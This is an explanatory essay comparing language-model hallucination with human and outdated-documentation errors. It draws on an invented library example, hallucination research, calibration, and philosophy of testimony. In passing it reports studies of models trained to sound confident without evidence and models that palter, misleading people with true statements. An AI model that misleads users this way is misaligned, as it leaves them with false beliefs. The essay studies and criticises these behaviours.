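# Language model hallucination and human error: do they differ in kind as sources of inaccuracy?

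## What hallucination, human error and outdated documentation are

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot run on such models. Most of their output is fluent and much of it is right, but some is false. Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, though philosophers dispute whether the word is apt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

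People also write false things. A manual can contain a mistake when it is published, or it can become wrong later because the product has changed. The second problem is common in software manuals because programmers change software constantly and often don't update the manuals. Whether a model's hallucination and a person's error differ in kind, or only in rate and circumstance, depends first on how each comes about.

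### How a language model produces text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and clean a very large amount of text from across the internet. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in that text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the Kalai paper, points out that no statement in the text is labelled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

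Post-training then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The rewards are based on which answers people prefer or, for mathematics and code, on whether a program finds the result correct.

When a user asks a question, a trained model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and its randomness is why asking for the same person's birthday three times can produce three different dates. Many products also offer web search, which gives the model retrieved pages before it answers. Search helps when a good page exists, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it does not eliminate hallucination, because the usual tests of models still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

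### How people write documentation and how it goes stale

Software engineers write most documentation themselves, mostly as comments in the code, according to Google's handbook *Software Engineering at Google*. The handbook recommends up to three reviews, by an expert for accuracy, a newcomer for clarity, and a technical writer for consistency. Google requires a review for every piece of code, but engineers accept that rule less universally for documents. Programmers can also write automatic tests that fail when a change breaks the code, but they mostly have no such tests for prose.

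Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) write in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* that documents go out of date "silently". No crash or error message appears, and the programmer who made the change often does not realise that it has made a page false. On 1 June 2018, a change to glog, one of Google's public projects, renamed the setting `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` to `DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE`. A page of installation instructions kept the old name until Tan and colleagues reported it, and the maintainer then deleted the page.

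Google partly addresses outdated documentation with "freshness dates", which record in each document who owns it and when somebody last reviewed it, and trigger an automatic email if nobody has touched it for, say, three months. Documents are normally neglected, though. When Google retired an internal wiki, about 90% of its documents had not been viewed or updated in the previous few months.

### Four wrong lines about one parameter

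An invented software library has a function `connect`, which opens a connection to another computer. In version 1, a setting, or parameter, called `timeout` limits the wait to a given number of seconds. In version 2, the developers rename it `deadline` and drop the old name. A programmer using version 2 who wants the program to give up after thirty seconds should write `connect(deadline=30)`. The following four lines are wrong.

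| Where the line stands | The line | Kind of error | Was it ever right? | Result in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 manual, still online | `connect(timeout=30)` | Outdated document | Yes, until the rename | Error message |
| Version 2 manual | `connect(deadline=30000)` | Original human error | No | Runs, and may wait over eight hours |
| Model's answer, learned from the old manual | `connect(timeout=30)` | Inherited error | For version 1 only | Error message |
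| Another model's answer | `connect(max_wait=30)` | Fabrication | No | Error message |

An outdated document was true when its author wrote it but became false because the thing it describes changed. An original human error was false from the start because its author slipped, misunderstood something or copied carelessly. Here the author of the new manual assumed that `deadline` counts milliseconds and never tested the call.

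An inherited error is a false statement that a model repeats from its training text or from a document it was given. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes how this usually happens in programming. The training text mixes code for old and new versions of a library, and the model keeps recommending the old usage after the library has changed. The error can also come from a document supplied with the request. Programmers who use AI coding agents, which edit and run code on their own, often keep a file in the project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells the agents how to work there. If that file still recommends `timeout`, it can pass the error on.

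A fabrication is a hallucination whose specific content, such as a function name or a citation, appears in no source. One example is `max_wait`, which the library has never included.

The old manual and the third text contain exactly the same line. A reader who sees only that line cannot tell which text it came from, so if these errors differ in kind, the difference cannot be in the wording.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) sorts real errors in much this way. It catalogues the public functions and parameters in 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, and checks every wrong name a model produces against that catalogue. A name that exists only in some other version is "anachronistic", like `timeout`, and a name found in no version is "unknown", like `max_wait`. When models were asked for functions, however, their most common mistake was to give one that exists in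 the requested version but is the wrong one. Such errors are hard to classify as inherited or fabricated, because the name has a source but the claim may not. The models were tested without tools or extended reasoning, so the results concern what they retained from training, not what a product with search would output.

It is fairly easy to get a language model to fabricate information. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 openly available models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a software package that does not exist. Sixteen answered as if it existed. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an installation command, a set of options and a security tip. An attacker who registers the invented name can deliver malicious code to anyone who follows such instructions. Because the request supplied the false name, the result shows how models handle a false premise, not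 how often they invent packages unprompted.

Dasu and colleagues also distinguish hallucinated code from an ordinary bug by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix it without changing what the code refers to. By this test, `deadline=30000` is an ordinary bug because only the number is wrong, while `max_wait` is hallucinated because the name itself has to change.

### False, or only unsupported?

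Researchers use the word hallucination in different ways. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any detail that the source did not support, even a true one. Later its meaning shifted towards false statements about the world. They give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That answer might count as a hallucination to a summarisation researcher but not to one who tests general knowledge.

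Liu and colleagues want anyone who uses the word "hallucination" to state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Stating these clears up the `timeout` case. The line is false when measured against version 2, but correct if the user provides the version 1 manual and asks what it recommends.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, unlike those who equate it with falsehood. An answer that matches the training data but is wrong because the world has changed "should not be considered a hallucination". In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. If it names Tokyo, it is wrong but has not hallucinated. A true answer can also be a hallucination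 under this definition. If the user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and the model answers "Paris", it has contradicted its source. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, also considers whether an answer is supported, and in one test counts any answer given without evidence as a hallucination, which would include a correct guess of `deadline`.

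*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) instead uses a textbook definition of hallucination, "not faithful to the facts of the world", and treats the existing libraries as the facts. Under that definition, both `timeout` and `max_wait` are hallucinations in version 2, whereas only `max_wait` is one under Bang's.

For a comparison with human error, it is better to test whether a claim is true of the world, because that test applies to both manuals and models. Nobody judges a manual by whether it agrees with what its author once read. Bang's distinction is still useful for separating inherited error from fabrication, but this is hard to do in practice because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues themselves build questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it.

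### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Sources also differ in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. A source's confidence can fail to distinguish its true statements from its false ones, or fail to match how often it is right. Suppose sources A and B make the same ten statements, eight of them true. A attaches 80% confidence to every statement. B attaches 60% to the eight true ones and 50% to the two false ones.

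Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A is perfectly calibrated because its 80% statements are true 80% of the time. B is badly calibrated because its 60% statements are always true and its 50% statements are never true.

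Discrimination is the ability to give true statements more confidence than false ones, regardless of the average confidence level. Pairing each true statement with each false one gives sixteen pairs. B gives the true statement more confidence in every pair, so it scores sixteen. A gives both statements the same confidence every time, and because a tie is worth half a point, it scores eight, the same as random guessing would on average.

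B is more useful for many purposes. If it abstains (stays silent or answers "I don't know" instead of guessing) whenever its confidence is under 55%, it gives eight right answers and no wrong ones. A can't do the same, because any confidence cut-off keeps all ten of its statements or none.

OpenAI published a comparison of two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini scores higher if only right answers count, but gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

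To reward abstention, Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering with confidence *p* then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. For *t* = 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. This looks like an original human error, and readers can catch it with simple arithmetic.

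### Four questions inside "differ in kind"

To ask whether hallucination and human error differ in kind is to ask at least four things, and the answers need not agree.

These errors have different causes. A rename made the old manual false, and an unchecked assumption introduced an error into the new one. The inherited `timeout` came from text that was once correct. `max_wait` didn't come from any text and, if Kalai and colleagues are right, resulted from statistical pressures in training.

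The two manuals may also differ in how their writers related to the truth. Whoever wrote the old manual may well have run `connect(timeout=30)` and watched it work, while the new manual's writer had a belief about milliseconds and did not check it. Whether a model has any comparable relation to the truth is contested. The answer matters for testimony, the philosophers' term for learning that something is true by being told so, in speech or writing.

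The four lines all sound equally confident, because each is a plain instruction with no warning. A manual can carry a date showing how current it is, and a model can hedge. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, however, 66% of the hallucinations were complete answers with no caveat.

Finally, the errors differ in how a reader could find them. Running the code exposes `timeout` and `max_wait` at once, but not `deadline=30000`, which the computer accepts. The release notes cover `timeout` but not `max_wait`. Running the code would also miss `timeout` if the developers had kept the old name working, and Cipollone and colleagues warn that outdated calls often still run. With a model, a reader can also ask again and see whether the answer changes, as it did for Kalai's birthday. This probably works better on guesses than on inherited errors. Hintsanen tried an automatic check that relied partly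 on such agreement. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, it missed 70% of the cases with GPT-4o because the model picked one source and kept repeating it, though there were only ten such cases.

A difference in error rate doesn't answer any of the four questions. If a manual has three false sentences in a hundred and a model has thirty, a reader has good reason to open the manual first. But a new model with only three could still produce `max_wait` in the same way, in the same confident tone, and leave the reader with the same ways to catch it.

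## Philosophical arguments about whether the author's understanding matters

Whoever wrote `connect(timeout=30)` in the version 1 manual probably understood what the line did. A model can produce the parameter `max_wait` without anyone ever having thought it existed. The philosophical case for a difference in kind builds on this contrast, so it mostly concerns the writer's relation to the truth. Opponents answer either that models do have some relation to the truth, or that readers never needed human authors to have one.

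### Falsehoods that nobody believed

Anqi Shao, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that hallucinations are a new form of misinformation. In *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), Shao defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence. Researchers usually explain human misinformation by cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive. Shao argues that none of these explanations fits a model, because a model has no beliefs, no intent and no "epistemic awareness" that would let it recognise a falsehood before producing it. An earlier version of the essay, *Beyond Misinformation* (2025), calls the absence of human-like knowledge processing and intention "the core theoretical distinction".

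Shao arranges inaccuracies on a ring according to how much control people had over them. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician chooses the falsehood. Developers who train an image generator to show diverse groups may cause historical inaccuracies without choosing any particular one. Shao places hallucinations where human control is weakest, because the user types a question and the system produces the specific false content.

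These arguments don't depend on how often models are wrong. Shao mentions a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with broad consensus. On Shao's account, each invented reference would still be a falsehood that nobody believed.

Shao's comparison is weak because it sets hallucination against bias, motive and deceit, which leave out the most ordinary errors in manuals. The glog installation page became false when a programmer renamed a setting somewhere else, and at that moment nobody believed or intended anything about the page. Lack of intent therefore can't distinguish a hallucination from an outdated document. The difference is that a person once believed what the outdated document says, and had good reason to.

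Shao's opening example doesn't help either. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system inherited this error from a story a person wrote, and people fall for satire too. A court case invented by the system would have been a better example.

Shao also concludes that existing remedies, such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy, often assume an intentional communicator. That is plausible for reminders, if the communicator is the one who needs reminding. It is less plausible for fact-checking, because a reader can check `timeout` against the release notes without knowing whether `timeout` came from a person or a model. Shao more convincingly observes that a hallucination often has no identifiable author for a reader to challenge, though the same is true of many old manuals.

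In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) argue that readers are partly responsible for errors. They had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed errors pass. However, they judged only model output, so the study gives no reason to think they would judge a fluently written manual differently.

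### Indifference to the truth

A second argument comes from Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005), an essay about people. It retells a story by Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. After having her tonsils out, she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted, and replied that she did not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt reads Wittgenstein as objecting that Pascal "is not even trying" to get it right, rather than that she lied or made a careless mistake.

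For Frankfurt, indifference to how things really are is the essence of bullshit. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he wants to lead people away from it. A bullshitter picks whatever statements suit his purpose, and some of them may be true. Frankfurt compares the bullshitter's statements to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy but is still fake because of how it was made.

In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this to ChatGPT. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers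 built it to produce convincing text. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth. They admit that a rock is indifferent too, but a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like assertions. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, which would require treating ChatGPT's function of passing for a normal speaker as something like an intention.

David Weinberger describes the process similarly but rejects the word. In KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS*, he compares a model to a person who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that has some real ones. A model computes the likely next fragment in the same way whether the result is `deadline`, which exists, or `max_wait`, which does not. Weinberger therefore calls all of a model's statements hallucinations, whether true or false.

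If these arguments work, they establish a difference between the sources, not between the errors. A model's indifference to truth would count against its correct answers as much as its wrong ones. Frankfurt's distinction also doesn't neatly separate people from machines. His best examples are advertising, public relations and politics, and he says that Pascal would be no better off if she had mindlessly repeated the phrase from someone else. The author who wrote `deadline=30000` believing the number meant milliseconds made a careless mistake. An author who wrote the same line by putting in any plausible number, to finish the page before the weekend, was bullshitting, and so, arguably, are people who cite papers they have not read.

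Weinberger's point about the process also proves less than it seems. A witness with good eyesight recognises most faces correctly and some wrongly, using the same eyes each time, yet nobody concludes that the correct identifications are luck. The test is whether the process responds to the facts, and Weinberger concedes that it is "no accident" that most model output is true, because most of what people have written contains truths about the world.

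In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, the political theorist Andrew Routledge (2025) uses that concession to reply that a model can track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. Routledge adds that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody would accuse the actor of bullshitting.

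The compass is a good comparison partly because, near the magnetic pole, it is a poor guide to geographic north even though its needle works as usual. Similarly, when a model is asked about a little-used library, its training text may contain too little about that library for the most probable name to be the real one.

Hicks and his colleagues foresaw part of this reply. They accept that a bullshitter can do better than chance but maintain that ChatGPT's function is still to imitate human speech. The dispute therefore depends on what a model's function is. Routledge's journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), draws on philosophical theories of function, including one that Larry Wright published in 1973. Roughly, Wright held that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of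 the pumping. By that test, when developers reward answers in mathematics and code that a program has found correct, producing correct answers is part of the reason the model has the parameters it has. It is therefore too simple, at least in those areas, to call the design indifferent to truth.

### Training that rewards sounding sure

In *The Polite Liar* (2025), Bentley DeVilling bases a similar charge on post-training. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and DeVilling says they tend to prefer complete, confident answers to ones that admit doubt. A model trained on their preferences learns to sound reliable whether or not it has any evidence. For example, a chatbot with no access to shipping data may say that a parcel will arrive in three to five business days. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference". He judges a model's statements by the evidence available to the system, without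 assuming it has beliefs or intentions, so his argument applies even if models have no minds.

One of the examples is weak. A user asked a coding assistant to use "the hypothetical library 'FastJSON'", and the assistant supplied code and added that the library was faster than the standard one. The user had called the library hypothetical, so inventing some code was reasonable, and only the claim about speed was out of place.

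A model's calibration helps a reader only if the model's wording reflects its confidence. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a reader has no way to tell that 30% of them are wrong.

Manuals are not obviously better at conveying uncertainty. An engineer who is 70% sure that `deadline` counts seconds will probably still write `connect(deadline=30)` with no comment.

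DeVilling's claim is also about a training method that developers can change, and DeVilling proposes changing it to reward justified confidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also links indifference to the truth with training. It introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent a model is, and reports that training on human feedback was associated with more indifference and more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. If the amount of indifference changes with training, it is not simply built into word prediction, as the argument of Hicks and his colleagues suggests it is. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions, also shows that a developer can get a model to abstain often. If developers can reduce the difference between models and people by changing the rewards, it looks more like a difference of circumstance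 than one of kind.

### Taking somebody's word for it

These arguments all concern the source. A reader of a manual has a different problem, which philosophers discuss under the heading of testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* examines what could justify a hearer in just taking a speaker's word, given that people can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly.

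Richard Moran defends what is known as the assurance view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). On this view, a speaker who tells someone something freely assumes responsibility for its truth. This gives the hearer a reason for belief essentially different from ordinary evidence, because the hearer believes the speaker and not only the statement. Graham gives an example in a review of Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If a host walks to the fridge, obviously wanting another beer, a guest has evidence that there is beer in it. If the host says there is beer in the fridge, the guest also has the host's word. Edward Hinchman holds a related view in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005). He treats telling as an invitation in which the speaker takes on part of the responsibility for what the hearer comes to believe.

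One consequence is that the hearer can pass a challenge back to the speaker. If a colleague asks a programmer why her code says `deadline`, she can answer that the library's maintainer told her so, and the maintainer is then responsible for defending the claim.

On the assurance view, the old manual and the model are quite different. The manual's author vouched for `timeout` in version 1, and that assurance stands even though the author has left the company. But the author never vouched for version 2, so a reader who applies the line there relies on an assurance nobody gave. There is also no one left to answer a reader who challenges the line. Google's freshness dates partly solve this problem because they name an owner, who in effect renews the assurance by reviewing the page.

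On Moran's view, a model's answer seems to come with no promise, even when it is right. A company can still be answerable for what its chatbot produces. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. But paying for the harm afterwards is different from considering the sentence and vouching for it. A programmer who tests a model's line before putting it in a manual does vouch for it, so readers then have a person's assurance.

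This looks like a difference in kind in the writer's relation to the truth, or more exactly to the reader. It is less clear how much this should matter to someone who only wants the right parameter. Graham replies that many philosophers use "reason" and "evidence" interchangeably, and that in this sense an assurance is one more type of evidence. If so, a model's output can be evidence too, of a different type and perhaps sometimes better. An assurance can also be wrong, as it was when the author took full responsibility for `connect(deadline=30000)` without ever running it. Moran himself does not hold that an assurance is always a good reason, since that depends on further conditions, such as what the speaker is in a position to know.

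*Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, adds that hearers need evidence even to work out what a speaker is vouching for. It mentions a Louisiana case in which a judge found a suspect's request for "a lawyer dog" too ambiguous to count as asking for a lawyer. Readers of a chatbot's answer also have to interpret what they read. The answer is worded as if somebody were telling them something, and they need to know something about its origin to see that perhaps nobody is telling them anything.

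### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey rejects the idea that a hearer learns from the speaker's beliefs. Her best-known example, which Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* also discusses, is Stella, a devoutly religious schoolteacher who does not believe in evolution. Stella thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports, so she prepares accurate notes from good library books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey concludes that the children come to know this, although Stella neither knows nor believes it.

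Lackey judges testimony by whether the speaker's words are reliable. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2008), the testimony must be "reliable, safe and sensitive". It is sensitive if the speaker would not have made the statement had it been false, and safe if the speaker could not easily have made it falsely.

Applied to the invented library, these tests do not separate people from models. When the first author ran the call and wrote down `timeout`, the statement was sensitive, because the author would have written a different name if the parameter had had one. After the rename it was no longer sensitive, because the page stayed the same whatever the developers did. A model whose training ended before the rename is in the same position as the page. A model that reads the current release notes before answering might do better than either the page or the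 older model. `max_wait` fails every test, and so does `deadline=30000`, which a person wrote.

Those who think the author's understanding matters have two good replies to the example of Stella. The first, made by critics of the example, is that somebody in the chain did know. Stella got her lesson from books, and biologists who understood evolution wrote or informed them. A model that repeats a true statement from its training text may be part of a similar chain, but a model that invents a name is not. The second reply is that Stella lacks only belief. She understands the theory, judges which books are trustworthy and cares whether her pupils get an accurate account. The example therefore shows that testimony can work without belief, but not that it can work without understanding, which critics say language models lack.

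Reliability also depends on the subject. A model may be nearly always right about a popular Python library and mostly wrong about an obscure one, and a reader may not know which case applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses whether it is enough for a source to be reliable or whether the hearer also needs grounds for thinking it is. Those who think the hearer needs grounds will want to know a model's record on the subject at hand. They should want the same for a manual, whose publisher and date give at least a hint of its reliability.

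### Reading a model like a thermometer

People trust thermometers without supposing that a thermometer believes anything. If nobody vouches for a model's sentences, perhaps readers should treat them as instrument readings. Readers would then need to know how often the model is right and under what conditions, but not whether it understands what it writes.

An abandoned manual is like the last entry in a temperature log. It records what somebody found on a certain date, which may have been accurate then but doesn't show what has changed since.

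A language model fits the instrument view less well than a thermometer does. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its errors are fairly regular, so a laboratory can test it at a few points and trust its readings in between. A language model answers questions about anything. A good result on one library is weak evidence about the next, a small change in wording may change the answer, and random sampling can produce different answers to the same question. Anyone who wants to use a model as an instrument therefore needs a separate record of its accuracy for each type of question. Unlike a thermometer, a model can also supply reasons for a wrong answer, and those reasons come from the same process as the answer.

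Trusting a thermometer usually also depends indirectly on testimony, because the buyer relies on a manufacturer who tested the device and stated its accuracy. Language model developers publish test results too, but these are averages, and a reader can't easily apply them to one question about one parameter.

### Does human text reflect understanding?

The case for a difference in kind assumes that people understand what they write and models do not. The assumption about people is only partly true. A technical writer may describe a function from an engineer's notes without having used it, and programmers paste examples from older pages. In such cases, somebody may have understood the text once, but perhaps not the person who published it.

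An author's understanding helps most when something has to change. An author who knows what `timeout` does can, on hearing of the rename, correct that line and every other line that depends on it, and could explain whether the limit covers the whole connection or only the first reply. This is the best reason to care about the author's understanding, but it applies only while the author is available to make corrections or answer questions. A model given the error message from version 2 can often correct the line too, whether or not that ability counts as understanding.

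The best-known argument that language models lack understanding is still that of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intents, which are the things speakers want to achieve with words and which usually concern the world outside language. They argue that text by itself is only form, so a system that learns from text alone has no way to learn this relation.

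Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of them. Small talk goes smoothly. Then the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so its answer is useless. They argue likewise that a system given only the text of Java programs, and never their inputs and outputs, cannot learn what the programs do.

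They limited this conclusion to training on form alone. Post-training adds people's ratings and the results of running code, and many models also take in images. These inputs connect such models, if only weakly, to something besides text, so the argument needs further steps to apply to them.

Experiments have also tested what a model can learn from predicting sequences alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), they report that they could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that internal record, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on New York taxi routes. The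 models nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their predictions contained streets that do not exist, and the models handled detours badly. Both teams used models built for the purpose, so neither result settles what a commercial chatbot understands. Together, the results suggest that a model, like many human authors, can have an internal picture of its subject that is accurate in some places and wrong in others.

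Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to things even if the model understands little about them. Someone who knows almost nothing about a historical figure can still refer to that person by using the name as other people use it, and words in a model's training text have the same history of use. If this argument is right, `connect(timeout=30)` is a meaningful claim about a real library, and a false one for version 2, whether a person or a model wrote it.

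In mathematics, the author's understanding can make almost no difference to whether readers should accept a result. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs of open problems in formal languages such as Lean, which let a small program check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If every step does, the theorem holds, whether or not the system believed or understood anything. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they intended. Proofs that mathematicians write in Lean need the same two checks, so readers have the same grounds for accepting them.

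Few sentences in a manual can be checked that thoroughly. Even running the code would not reveal the error in `deadline=30000`, and no program can verify a paragraph of advice on when to set a deadline. Readers have to rely on the source for such claims, so it matters most there that the author understood the subject and can still answer for what they wrote.

### What to call the error

The dispute over the word "hallucination" repeats these disagreements. Tshilidzi Marwala, writing for the United Nations University in *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025), calls it a lazy and misleading metaphor because a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, whereas a model perceives nothing. Marwala also thinks the word makes the fault sound mysterious and shifts blame from the developers to the machine. Hicks and his colleagues share the objection about perception,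 and add that a model is operating normally when it gives a false answer.

Marwala suggests "model confabulation", among other terms. Patients with certain memory disorders confabulate when they fill a gap with an invented memory that they sincerely believe is real. The term captures the plausible detail of model errors and the lack of deceit. But it implies a memory and a sincere belief, so those who object to "hallucination" because models have no inner life should object to "confabulation" too. It also suits only errors that resemble a filled gap, such as the invented `max_wait`, and not `timeout`, which was repeated from an old manual.

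"Error" is plainer, and Marwala also describes a hallucination as a "prediction error". That phrase is not quite right, since a model may predict very well what a helpful answer would look like and still name a parameter that does not exist. Weinberger instead objects that if someone answers a true-or-false test by flipping a coin, it is misleading to say they made a mistake on question seven, because they were never trying to answer it. This objection applies to "mistake", which suggests a failed attempt, but less to "error", which people apply to thermometers without implying that a thermometer tries to do anything. Used that way, "error" describes the sentence and leaves open how it came about, so it covers all four wrong lines about `connect`. The invented ones still need a narrower term, and "hallucination" can serve without implying that anything was perceived, just as "bug" in programming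 doesn't imply an insect.

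## Mathematical theory of how each kind of error arises

No document about the invented library mentions `max_wait`, so copying can't explain why a model produced it. Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in their September 2025 preprint. They prove that a model that reproduces the statistics of its training text should produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true. The proof treats the model as a list of probabilities, so it doesn't depend on neural networks or on predicting one word at a time.

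### From recognising true statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible strings, meaning text that somebody might write rather than gibberish, and divide it into valid strings and errors. For hallucinations, an error is any string that contains a falsehood, and "I don't know" is valid. A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, assigns a probability to every string. Its generative error rate is the total probability it assigns to errors, which is how often it produces one.

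They then consider a test called the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the test consists of valid strings, in the proportions in which they occur in the kind of text the model learned from. The other half consists of errors drawn at random. The task is to label each string as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it labels a string valid if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that it labels wrongly. With |V| for the number of valid strings, the theorem is:

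generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

For a person whose birthday never appeared in the training text, there are 365 strings of the form "she was born on" followed by a date, one valid and 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels all of them as errors. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one. Since the true date makes up half of the test, the misclassification rate is 50%, and doubling it gives 100%. Subtracting |V|/|E|, which is 1/364, and δ, which is zero here, gives the theorem's lower bound on the error rate, about 99.7%. The actual error rate for a random date is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

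The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Errors make up half of the test and are weighted equally, so each one counts for 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly labels an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces the error more than twice as often as the test includes it. Now suppose the model wrongly rejects valid strings that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. A model that matches the training text overall must still put about 30% of its probability on strings at or below the threshold. Nearly all of that must go to errors, because there are few valid strings and each rejected one gets at most 1/|E|.

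The |V|/|E| term accounts for that small remainder. It is negligible when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with dates, but it makes the theorem useless for a true-or-false question. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. A small δ means the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which concerns how often it produces certain text and not how much confidence it expresses to a reader.

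Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text, which is higher when the model gives the actual text a low probability. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution but 70% of the model's output. If the model's probabilities for those strings are multiplied by a factor *s* and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 is 0.70 − 0.60, which is δ. If the slope is not zero, a slightly different *s* would lower the loss. Training that has settled at a minimum should therefore leave δ near zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

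All of this holds even if the training text contains no false sentences. A model could avoid errors by reciting training documents at random, but it would then give no probability to true sentences that the documents omit. It could also avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. If half of the documents about a person give her birthday and half say that it is unknown, a model that always answers "I don't know" departs from the training text, with a δ of 0.5. This cancels the other terms, so the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

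### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one correct date, chosen at random, so nobody can work it out from other people's dates. A model can memorise every date in its training text, so the remaining problem is to estimate how often it will be asked about someone whose date isn't there.

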